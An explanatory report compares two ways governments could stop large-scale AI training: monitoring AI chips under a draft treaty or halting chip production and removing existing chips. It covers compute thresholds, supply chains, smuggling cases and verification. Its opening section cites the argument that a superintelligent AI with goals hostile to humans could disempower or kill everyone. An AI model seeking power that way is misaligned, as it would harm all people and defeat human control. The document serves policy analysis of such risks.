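# Monitoring or Banning AI Chips: Two Ways to Prevent Large-Scale AI Training

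## The two routes and the computing facts they rest on

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems on very large numbers of specialised processors, or AI chips. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and a single manufacturer in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Some researchers have concluded that governments could stop the training of ever more powerful AI by controlling this hardware, roughly as they limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium.

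Governments could prevent large-scale AI training in two ways. A chip prohibition would end production of AI chips, remove existing ones, or both, so that nobody had enough for large-scale training. Monitoring would allow the chips, but inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. Both are still proposals, and the evidence about how they would work comes from technical studies, weapons treaties, and the export controls that the United States and its allies already apply to chips.

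The people who propose such controls mostly want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarises their reasoning. A modern AI's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system would act in an unfamiliar situation. On this view, a superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with human survival could disempower or kill everyone, and there would be no second attempt. Experts disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or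 more if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Someone who doubts the extinction argument might still favour a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the use of AI to design biological weapons.

### What each route forbids

A prohibition bans the hardware itself, while a monitoring agreement restricts what people do with it. Suppose inspectors find a hall where 5,000 AI chips are running. If a prohibition covers existing chips, the inspectors need no further evidence of a breach. Under a monitoring agreement, the hall may be legal, and they still have to find out whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

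Existing treaties offer a rough model for each route. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to possess chemical weapons. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and, as Scher and colleagues note, have verifiably destroyed most of them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows civilian reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons.

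A ban on AI chips would also need inspectors. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses both routes and presents its ideas as first drafts. According to the essay, stopping AI chip production would be simple because so few companies can make the chips, but it still proposes monitoring key suppliers for signs of a secret supply chain. Phone processors and AI chips also come partly from the same infrastructure, so if phone production continued, monitors would have to check that the factories were making nothing else.

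Destroying existing chips also requires supervision, since an owner could report chips as scrap and keep them. Even under the monitoring agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and nobody may resell salvaged components without permission. A ban that covered existing chips would need similar rules for millions of chips instead of the occasional discarded batch. Some holders would report nothing, so inspectors would have to search for undeclared chips under either route.

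A ban therefore saves inspectors considerable work, because they don't have to establish what legal chips are doing. Confirming that a chip has been destroyed takes one visit and a certificate, whereas a working chip must be monitored for as long as it runs. Legal chips also make illegal ones easier to hide, because a lorry full of AI chips looks like ordinary freight where data centres are lawful.

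In practice the proposals mix the two routes. A production moratorium, meaning a halt to making new AI chips, leaves existing chips in place, and the website essay would allow monitoring for those that still run services such as ChatGPT. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses prohibition as its fallback. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has published a plain-language version of the draft. MIRI's *Summary* says that chip factories must submit to monitoring or shut down, and that a data centre must close if inspectors cannot verify its chips.

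### Chips, operations, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing enormous amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, but Google and Amazon also design their own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's H100, a standard model, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

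Developers use these chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It begins with pre-training on very large datasets and continues with later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the parameters according to the results. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, without changing its parameters.

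The same chips can both train AI models and run them, so a government that removes the chips loses chatbots as well as training runs, while one that keeps them has to tell the two activities apart. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it did, which helps a little. But a company with hundreds of millions of users runs many copies at once, and the chips that serve those users could also train a model.

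The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10²² FLOP is a hundredth of that.

Scher and colleagues count chips in H100-equivalents, because a rule based on the number of chips would treat a slow chip and a fast one alike. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, which they put at 989 trillion FLOP per second for numbers stored in 16 bits. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents.

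The number of bits matters because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI says that, as a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles the speed, and the industry has moved from 32 bits down to 8 or even 4. An H100 working in 8 bits therefore performs about 1,980 trillion FLOP per second. Someone might argue that an 8-bit operation is only half an operation, so the draft agreement closes that loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

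### The most detailed design for monitoring

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025. Their institute, MIRI, publicly advocates a halt to superintelligence. They treat the draft's numbers as best guesses, open to negotiation, and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist. The draft, which has fifteen articles with commentary on each, is still the fullest account of what governments would have to do if they chose monitoring.

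The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would hold a veto. A technical body would keep the records, inspect facilities and revise the limits; in an emergency its director could tighten a limit at once, for thirty days, without waiting for the two governments. At the centre are three training thresholds, all in total FLOP:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an older model is illegal. This rule covers models from before the agreement, many of which are already larger than the first limit would allow and are free for anyone to download. Governments could not recall them, but they could stop people from improving them much.
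- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer needs permission. It must hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data, use only techniques from an approved list and obtain written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body can stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions to allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

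Scher and colleagues set limits on the arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP, because a developer can estimate it in advance. They say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a rule that applied only afterwards would come too late. They compare their thresholds to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The specific cap left less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

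A limit on total FLOP is hard to enforce by itself because a training run leaves little trace outside the building. The draft therefore also limits hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body and that inspectors can reach. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job. The draft also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed both limits.

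Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and gather them into declared sites, which Scher and colleagues call consolidation. They would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Inspectors would then apply chip-use verification methods to establish what kind of work the known chips are doing.

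Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a set this size to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and very few private individuals own that many. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody linked them together or moved them to escape notice.

### How long a training run takes

The two kinds of limit fit together through a simple formula:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

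Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A reasonable working figure is 50 per cent, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

The largest cluster that could legally stay outside a declared facility is sixteen H100s. Working in 8-bit precision at 50 per cent utilisation, they perform 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or just over seven days, which matches the "around one week" given by Scher and colleagues. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. In 16-bit precision, both times double.

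The cluster limit is a strong barrier at the top threshold and a weak one lower down. Breaking the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on sixteen undeclared chips would mean running them without interruption for two years, during which an informant might come forward or the technical body might lower the limits. The ban on further training of older models is easier to evade, because the same chips reach its 10²³ FLOP limit in 73 days. They can pass the 10²² FLOP line, where supervision starts, in a week. Scher and colleagues accept this gap knowingly. They chose 10²² so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they judge that models of that size have so far been harmless.

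The calculation also assumes that the sixteen chips are not linked to others. The formula contains only the total number of chips, so a hundred such clusters working as one would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if the links between them did not slow the work. This is why the draft forbids networking small clusters and defines a cluster by connection speed as well as location.

Today's largest training runs far exceed all of these limits. Our World in Data reported on 2 December 2026, using Epoch AI's records, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 940 times the level at which the draft would ban training. Epoch AI's previous record was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, and it finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 940-fold increase takes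 a little over four years.

When developers publish no figure, as is often the case, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design, the hardware or, at worst, the model's test results. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, these estimates can be off by a factor of 3 in the best-documented cases and 31 in the most speculative. Even if the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the run would still have been about 30 times the draft's legal maximum. The database could also understate the largest runs, perhaps by more, because about half of its notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

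Scher and colleagues describe their limit as slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was unusually efficient to train. The limit was already hundreds of times lower than the largest training runs of that summer. They wanted a wide margin, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. But the margin means that a government that signed would be giving up the kind of training its leading companies now do.

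OpenAI used a correspondingly large amount of hardware. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* model. With the same assumptions as before, H100s would need these times:

| Total FLOP | What it corresponds to | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
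|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Supervision begins | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on all training | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | GPT-6 Astra | 1,900 years | 30 years | 110 days |

The bottom row shows why frontier training has needed so many chips running for months. Developers can use fewer chips if they train for longer, but only within limits. A thirty-year run is impractical, and even a run of two or three years would finish with outdated methods on outdated chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have supplied only about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so most of it must have come from more chips, faster chips and better use of them. The chips in OpenAI's cluster belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is faster than the H100, and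 the actual run may have taken well under 110 days.

Both routes rely on this scale. A hundred thousand chips at 1,000 watts each draw 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a site that large is difficult to build in secret. According to the website essay, states could find and monitor every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

The right-hand column shows a difficulty with monitoring. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can use up the legal allowance in about three hours and repeat the largest known training run in under four months. The biggest data centre in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and could repeat that run in sixteen days. An agreement that leaves such sites standing depends on inspectors noticing a violation, and governments acting on it,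 within that time.

Scher and colleagues raise this objection too. They call it a breakout, in which a state breaks the rules and finishes before others can stop it. They write that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

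## Halting the production of AI chips

Every new AI chip makes a breakout a little easier, because a state that decided to break the rules would start with more hardware. Very few companies can do the hardest steps of chip production. Governments could order those companies to stop, or let them continue and track each chip to a declared facility.

### How companies make an AI chip

Production begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use it. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its optics, which probably no other company could supply.

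A chip factory, or fab, uses these machines to make the logic chip, the part that does the arithmetic. A modern fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. It makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants can run. (Smaller numbers denote newer processes.)

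A logic chip is useful for large-scale AI only if data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, provides that speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce HBM on a large scale. Packaging then joins the memory and the logic chip into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and no competitor matches its packaging method in scale or in the share of units that work.

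Server assembly is much less concentrated. Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others put the finished units into servers and sell them to data centres. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, relies on other companies to manufacture them.

A worldwide halt would therefore need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a separate agreement with the agency and the United States.

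### China's own production

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines. China has responded by building up its own supply chain. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines. According to PauseAI's information from 2024, SMIC made 7-nanometre AI chips with older lithography and could reach 5 nanometres the same way, but many of its chips were defective. China's own lithography company, SMEE, had only reached 28 nanometres.

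Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series. In September 2026 it brought forward the release of the training version of its next model, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The chip goes on sale in 2027, and Huawei's products still trail Nvidia's best, as The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

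Chinese chips are nevertheless replacing Nvidia's in China. Huawei and another chip designer, Cambricon, were on course to dominate the country's AI server market by June 2026, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Analysts quoted by Tom's Hardware expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90% of the domestic market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Export controls have kept that market short of chips, so these market shares are a poor guide to how many chips China can make.

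Memory is a serious bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

China's output is too small to replace TSMC's, but if TSMC halted production and SMIC did not, China would have the world's only growing supply of AI chips.

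### The production moratorium

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025), MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis proposed a worldwide halt to AI chip production. The basic version would not require anyone to check what existing chips were doing.

The plan assumes that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Forecasts at the time were that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and Barnett and colleagues expected near-term AI progress to depend on that growth. The chips for it are made in a few dozen advanced fabs, which are expensive, large and easy to disrupt.

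The main attraction of halting production is that rivals could check compliance themselves, without looking inside a data centre or examining anyone's code. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal whether a fab has shut down, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to verifying this or to watching for the construction of new fabs. They rate inspections of fabs that are still running lower, which would take significant effort to implement.

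Satellites can verify a halt only if a fab closes altogether. A fab that still made phone chips would look the same from space whether or not it also made AI chips. Barnett and colleagues write that the plan requires only that companies stop producing "new cutting-edge chips". If that means every advanced chip, rivals can check compliance from a distance, but the world loses its supply of new high-end phones. If it means only AI chips, inspectors have to go inside the fabs. They would still have less to do than under tracking, since any new AI chip they found would be a violation and they would not have to track where it went.

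Barnett and colleagues also claim that a single state could impose the moratorium as a last resort, and that this possibility might encourage rivals to cooperate. They do not explain how a state would do this, but one method would be to disable equipment. PauseAI reports that ASML's EUV machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. The Dutch government, perhaps under American pressure, might therefore be able to stop most advanced production remotely.

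But SMIC has no EUV machines to switch off. Stopping its fabs against China's will would probably take sabotage or military force, which would risk war. If the United States acted alone, it would therefore have more success stopping production in allied countries than in China, its main rival. PauseAI itself does not expect any single country to pause alone, because the economic incentives to continue are too strong and the country would fall behind its competitors.

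### Tracking chips from the factory

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let production continue under supervision. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. They would also monitor HBM production so that nobody could stockpile memory separately. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor in this way would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved its arrangements.

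Treaty members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Countries outside the treaty could normally buy neither chips nor equipment. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is typically in service for a few years, whereas a factory can go on producing chips for much longer. Without the stricter rule, a country might join the treaty, build a supply chain and then leave.

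The United States and China could also cap yearly output at a level that allowed modest growth and the replacement of ageing chips. A low cap would be closer in practice to a moratorium, because the world's AI computing power would hardly grow. Other articles restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how tracking might work. Companies would register their production sites and document every transfer of components. Inspectors would install cameras, interview employees, audit stocks and check that each fab had the capacity it claimed. Scher and Thiergart estimate these inspections could be ready within a year. Tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years, and may not be worthwhile for materials that have many uses besides AI.

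Arms control offers a partial precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor certain former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. But a chip fits in a pocket, and its appearance reveals little about what it can do, so inspectors would have to rely much more on records and on access to the production line.

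Scher and colleagues would allow both existing chips and continued production so that people can keep benefiting from AI. The right to make and own chips would also give countries a reason to join. They would ban all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. A ban would reduce the number of chips that could escape monitoring, but the world would lose any benefits the unmade chips might have brought. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as the worst case. They think it is unlikely to be necessary, because the concentration of chip production that makes a halt feasible also makes tracking feasible.

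### Telling AI chips from phone and gaming chips

Under either plan, inspectors need to be able to recognise an AI chip. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, but they consider today's AI chips easy to tell from phone chips. AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extensive circuitry for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. The packaging plant is a convenient place to check, because the memory and the processor are joined there.

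Gaming chips are harder to classify because they also multiply matrices quickly but generally use ordinary graphics memory. If a moratorium covered only chips with HBM, companies could keep making gaming chips, and designers could try to build AI chips around other kinds of memory. Older factories could also make AI chips. PauseAI notes that the American designer Groq has used a 14-nanometre process for its AI chips. The draft treaty therefore classes any chip made at 28 nanometres or below as advanced, and its definition of an AI chip may extend to hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

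The draft also measures a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 15,824 whether it works in 16 bits or in 8, so a designer gains nothing by advertising a chip's speed at a different precision.

For monitoring, Scher and colleagues mostly avoid having to classify chips by adding up the computing power in one place. A few gaming cards at home fall far below their limit of 16 H100-equivalents, while a warehouse full of them exceeds it. A production moratorium cannot work this way, because a fab needs to know whether it may make a particular design before anyone can tell where the chips will end up. The moratorium therefore needs a sharper definition of an AI chip than the treaty does, and designers would have a strong incentive to build chips that fell just outside it.

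### Smuggling under export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of tracking, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of around 140,000. These figures come from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

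Much of the evidence on AI chip smuggling comes from journalists. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites six news outlets that independently found signs of large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and another reportedly arranged a $103 million deal. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. Most of the Chinese sellers reporters interviewed said they used several distributors and shell companies abroad.

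The 2024 estimate is well above CNAS's October 2023 forecast that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS, 2023).

Epoch AI instead added up individual smuggling allegations, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or produced itself. Epoch AI cautions that the true figure could be higher or lower, partly because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. It also estimates smuggling from the resale market, but that calculation reuses parts of CNAS's work, so the two estimates are not independent. Scher and colleagues give a wider range of 100,000 to one million smuggled H100s.

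In the largest recent smuggling case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). On 8 December they added to the case a Chinese businessman who allegedly used his own companies to hide the real buyers. According to the indictment, the group passed American inspections by displaying replica servers after the real ones had already gone to China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). The charges have not yet come to trial.

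The 2,400-chip order works out to $50,000 per H100, including the server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under six hours. This comparison is rough because newer chips cost more and are faster.

Replica servers would not fool an inspector who switched on the machines and checked each chip's identity against a register. But inspections at the destination cover only part of the chips' journey. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 11 possible smuggling tactics across four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port and passing through third countries. It concludes that smuggling is probably more common than people suspect.

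Tracking chips under a treaty should allow less smuggling than export controls do. American officials are trying to keep chips out of China, whose government wants them, and they rely on occasional inspections in third countries. The draft treaty would oblige China to help stop smuggling, and a chip that failed to arrive at its declared facility would be missing from the register.

Even a small leak of chips could be dangerous. If 140,000 H100s were gathered in one data centre, they could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra in about 80 days. That many chips is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, so a tracking system that accounted for 99 per cent of chips would not be good enough. A moratorium on production would better prevent such leaks because smugglers would have no new chips to divert, although they could still trade in old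 ones.

### Whether enough chips already exist

The moratorium's weak point is the hardware companies have already bought. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon it begins. If the forecast of tenfold growth in two years has held, the world has about five times as much AI computing power in December 2026 as it had when they published.

Existing chips could support much larger training runs. Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle could repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in sixteen days, so in a year it could complete one about 23 times as large. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so this single site could support roughly two more years of growth. If all 20 million chips were as fast as an H100 and could somehow work together, in 110 days they could do 200 times as much training as GPT-6 Astra needed, equivalent to a little over three years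 of growth.

Halting chip production today would not immediately stop training runs from growing. It would prevent dangerous AI only if such AI needed far more computation than existing chips can supply. Nobody knows how much computation it would need, and some of today's systems already do research-level mathematics.

Barnett and colleagues go further and suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. That seems optimistic. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. After ten years at that rate, the same chips could do what now takes almost 60,000 times as many. A halt might slow this progress, since researchers need chips for their experiments, and old chips would gradually fail. But a delay of decades would require either that progress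 in methods slow dramatically or that dangerous AI need vastly more hardware than exists.

All three researchers also helped write the draft treaty, published four months later, which is stricter. It argues that controlling new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. The treaty has a more demanding aim, which is to ensure that every data centre capable of training superintelligence is monitored, but the argument applies equally to a moratorium that does not cover existing chips.

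### Whether a state could build a secret factory

A state that could make AI chips in secret would defeat both a moratorium and a tracking system. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible at present, because a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly. Scher and Thiergart also think that a secret supply chain would be very difficult to build, and that whistleblowers might be enough to expose one. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. Intelligence agencies might notice if many of these experts changed jobs or disappeared from public view.

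No known case shows how long a secret chip programme would take. The best available guide is China's open one, which has government support, many trained engineers and a large stock of foreign machines. Four years after the American controls began, China's chips still trail Nvidia's, supply is short and no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. A state that had to hide its fabs, suppliers and staff would presumably take longer, and one that started without a chip industry might need a decade or more.

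Cheating inside a known fab would be much quicker because the machines and skilled workers are already there, and a manager could hide a forbidden design among the phone chips. The state would still need HBM and packaging, so it would have to deceive inspectors at several plants or have a hidden source for each part. Huawei's unexplained memory supply suggests that this is somewhat plausible. Huawei sells its chips openly, but outsiders still do not know which company makes the memory, one of the most important components, although intelligence agencies may know more.

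A complete shutdown protects better against this kind of cheating, because any activity at a closed fab is suspicious. At a fab that still makes phone chips, inspectors would have to compare the wafers going in with the chips coming out and account for the difference, including defective chips.

Secret fabs would become more practical if dangerous AI could run on fewer or simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even then, a fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre using its chips. On their analysis, hidden data centres would therefore become a problem for an agreement before hidden fabs did.

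## Taking existing chips out of use

A halt to production would leave roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. Governments could take these chips out of use by ordering their owners to switch them off, seal them in storage, send them to another country or destroy them. Governments could also wait for the chips to wear out, but that would probably take many years.

### Switching chips off

Switching chips off is quick and wastes nothing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires it for any cluster that officials cannot verify, and inspectors must keep checking that the chips stay off. Switching them off is also the easiest form of removal to reverse, and Barnett and colleagues think a halt should be designed so that governments can reverse it once AI is safe.

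Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm that chips are off. If the operator cuts power to a whole building, inspectors can check how much power it draws, account for any backup generators and perhaps look for heat with thermal cameras. This may spare inspectors from going inside, but it also shuts down every ordinary computer in the building. If the operator unplugs only the AI chips, inspectors probably need cameras or regular visits. AI chips cannot run without racks, cooling and network equipment, so the operator could show that they are off by stacking them on a table.

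The owner can put switched-off chips back into use by plugging them in again. At a large declared site, inspectors would quickly see the jump in power use. They might not notice if someone moved the chips elsewhere, since switched-off chips produce no heat or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret data centre. Inspectors therefore have to count switched-off chips as well as monitor power use.

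### Sealing chips in storage

Storage makes counting easier. Workers take the chips out of their racks, inspectors check the serial numbers against the register, and the chips go into sealed containers in a guarded warehouse. The draft treaty has no separate rules for storage, but the tools already exist. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. To use the chips again, the owner would have to break the seals, move the chips and reinstall them, which takes longer than restoring power to chips left in their racks.

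A seal can show that somebody opened a container, but it cannot stop them. In December 2002 North Korea removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and cameras from its Yongbyon nuclear site, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods were in storage, and expelled the inspectors. It then extracted plutonium from the rods and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments knew what North Korea was doing but did not stop it.

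Chips hardly wear out in storage, so a government that seals its stock keeps most of its ability to resume training years later.

### Sending chips abroad

Moving chips abroad puts them beyond their owner's direct control. Under the draft treaty, a state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice. During that time, under supervision, it must either permanently disable its clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them to a place that the United States and China approve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires 90 days' notice.

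The rule is hardest to enforce when it matters most, which is when a government leaves the treaty to build superintelligence. That government has no reason to give up its chips before leaving, and the others would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues suggest some precautions against this. Governments could put important data centres in third countries from the start, so that the host could seize or destroy the chips if their owner withdrew. American and Chinese officials could also install kill switches in each other's clusters.

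Inspectors can confirm a transfer by watching the chips being loaded, following the shipping records and counting the chips on arrival. But foreign custody alone does not take chips out of use. The host could use them itself or hand them back under pressure, and the owner could keep using them over the internet unless someone switched them off.

Ukraine's experience may make governments wary of choosing a rival as host. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine received security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and by 1996 it had sent about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A small neutral country would be a less threatening host but might struggle to refuse a demand from Washington or Beijing.

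### Destroying chips

Under the draft treaty, AI chips may be destroyed only if officials approve the method, oversee the work and record it in a destruction certificate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, has the same rule but gives these duties to a new international agency. Both drafts leave the method of destruction to a later annex.

Iraq's history shows why the treaty forbids people from destroying hardware it treats as dangerous without supervision. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without United Nations inspectors present, and it kept poor records. Inspectors then spent years trying to establish whether the weapons were really gone. The suspicion that some had survived became part of the case for the 2003 invasion, after which searchers found no stockpiles.

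The main danger is that an owner hands over something other than the real chips, such as replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme. Inspectors would need to switch on each chip and check its identity before destroying it. Scher and Thiergart say that some chips, including the H100, contain a secret digital key that could help prove a chip's identity, but they doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable government.

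A broken chip may be unable to respond to such a test, but it may later be repaired. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen small companies that repair Nvidia chips which American rules bar from China. One company in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 a month, typically for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. Nvidia says that using restricted products without its approved support is a "nonstarter", but the demand for repairs suggests that some customers do so anyway.

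These repairs are a good reason for the draft treaty to count broken chips as working ones. Suppose a site with 700,000 H100s reports that 9 per cent of them fail each year, when only 4 per cent do. If inspectors accepted the reports, the site could secretly remove 35,000 working chips every year. The treaty's ban on unauthorised salvage addresses a related risk, that someone might repair a broken chip with parts from several others.

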